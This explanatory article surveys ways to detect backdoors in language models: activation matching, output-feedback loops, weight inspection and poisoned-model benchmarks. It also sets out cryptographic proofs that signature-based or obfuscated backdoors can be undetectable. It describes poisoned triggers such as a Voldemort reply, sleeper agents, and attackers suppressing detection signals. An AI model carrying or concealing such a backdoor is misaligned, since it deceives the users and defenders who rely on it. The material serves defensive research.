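A backdoor triggered by a topic may have no recurring phrase for the model to leak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the Haystack scanner's premise on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

This method needs a reference model that the defender believes to be clean, though it can come from a different family. The defender trains the reference to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor behaviour. The defender then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and looks for those where the hidden states differ most.

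Prompts close to the trigger also stand out, which gives the defender a clue. One poisoned model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. For that model, prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses nearly 4 above. For a public copy of a sleeper agent, the figures were 15 and 6.

The output is a ranking of prompts, so somebody has to read the top of the list and decide whether it looks suspicious. The ranking also depends on which prompts are in the collection. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for a popular topic like Harry Potter, but less so for a technical subject that only one company's staff ask about.

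A user who can't see the weights has fewer ways to scan a model. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each reply back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. Conversations that began with ordinary requests, such as one for a coffee recipe, sometimes drifted into a trigger. Only 19.2% of the starting prompts exposed a backdoor, but twenty prompts per model were enough to catch five of the six models. Of the alarms raised, 92% were correct. Repeating the same prompt without feeding back the replies worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. If the starting prompts had succeeded independently at 19.2%, twenty of them would have missed a given model only 1.4% of the time, so the one missed model suggests that some backdoors are much harder than average to reach this way.

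*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for a trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. The method often identified one of the trigger's tokens as the top candidate in a vocabulary of between 49,152 and 151,665 tokens. The paper also shows that an attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal it relies on without weakening the backdoor. The method may therefore catch careless attackers for some time, but a user can't assume that a skilled one has left the signal in place.

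False alarms can make a scanner useless even if it never misses a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an early test in which a scanner correctly identified all three backdoored models but marked all five clean ones "suspicious", so a hub that blocked every flagged model would have blocked all eight.

Teams usually test their scanners on models they poisoned themselves, so their detection rates are hard to compare. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers a common set of poisoned models for defenders who have the weights but not the training data. It reports that some of its models also scored very differently on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak. Such changes are worth investigating but don't prove poisoning, since Pallakonda and colleagues saw truthfulness scores fall after harmless fine-tuning.

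### What mathematicians have proved

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether any scanner could be certain to find a backdoor. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and considered two kinds of inspector. One can send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs, and the other can also read its weights. They call a backdoor undetectable if no inspector with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor.

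For the inspector who sees only answers, they use digital signatures, the same tool that lets publishers sign model files. The attacker treats each input x as a message m followed by a possible signature s, and adds a check to the clean classifier h:

- h′(x) = the attacker's choice, when Verify(public key, m, s) succeeds
- h′(x) = h(x) otherwise

The attacker, who holds the secret key, can turn almost any input into a trigger by changing a small part of it, such as the last digits of the amount on a loan application. Without the key, an inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original classifier h and the backdoored classifier h′ differ. The proof works for any classifier, as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

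Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a better chance of finding the backdoor because they can read the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from such a reader. Finding the check would be reason enough to reject the model, though the reader still could not work out a trigger. A scanner that depends on leaked triggers should also fail, since the model would contain only the public key and no trigger.

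They also constructed backdoors that remain undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. For one type of network, telling this distribution from one without the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice. For another type, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network of connections.

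Developers build language models differently, starting with random weights and adjusting them over many rounds of training. Those adjustments could destroy the secret pattern, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks trained in any way, provided the developer obfuscates them afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how it works. The paper also describes a version for language models, which additionally assumes a suitable method of hiding messages in ordinary text.

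| Result | Models covered | What the inspector can see | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Simple networks with a random, untrained layer | Weights and training data | Certain lattice or hidden-cluster problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated after training | All the obfuscated weights | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |

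Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Publishers of open-weight models don't normally obfuscate them, so an obfuscated network would itself be grounds for suspicion. Nobody has yet proved or disproved that an attacker can give an ordinary language model a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with the weights, so there is no guarantee that better scanners will eventually find every backdoor.

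The proofs are compatible with the successes of practical scanners because they concern backdoors designed so that finding them would mean breaking a cryptographic assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues searched for backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning had left behind, with no attempt to hide them. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably fail their stricter test, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them.

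An offline attack also loses much of the protection that cryptography offers. The signature construction depends on a trigger that only the attacker can produce, but a tester can try any trigger that occurs without the attacker's involvement, such as a date. An attacker could put a cryptographic trigger on a web page for an agent to read, but would then have to get the agent to visit that page.

### What a clean scan is worth

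Let p be the share of backdoored models among those a user might download, d the scanner's detection rate and f its false-positive rate. After a clean scan,

P(backdoor | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 1% of the models are backdoored, all with backdoors like those in the fixed-reply test. With d = 0.878 and f = 0, a clean scan reduces the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.12%. If the scanner can't detect half of the backdoors, the probability falls only to 0.56%. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models or how many of them today's scanners would detect, so a user can't calculate the true figure. But the example shows that the range of backdoors a scanner covers can matter more than its published detection rate.

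A model file that passes a Haystack scan is less likely to contain a fixed phrase that the model learned from many similar examples and that noticeably changes its replies. The scan provides little evidence about triggers that depend on context, and none about malicious code or an altered chat template in the same download. The user should record the file's fingerprint and repeat the scan after any further training, because the result applies only to the weights that were scanned.

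Targeted tests, such as running an agent with the date set in the future, can cover some of what a scanner misses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain. According to the report, the programme began with detection and later put more emphasis on limiting the effects of backdoors.

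An alarm is easier to interpret than a clean result because the Haystack scanner outputs a phrase that the user can try. If adding the phrase to a range of prompts changes little in the model's behaviour, the alarm was probably false. If the phrase reliably produces a strange reply, the model has a hidden behaviour, though not necessarily a malicious one. Some developers insert a harmless trigger so that they can later prove a model is theirs. A user who finds a trigger can ask the publisher about it, and should keep the model away from tools and credentials until the publisher gives a convincing explanation.
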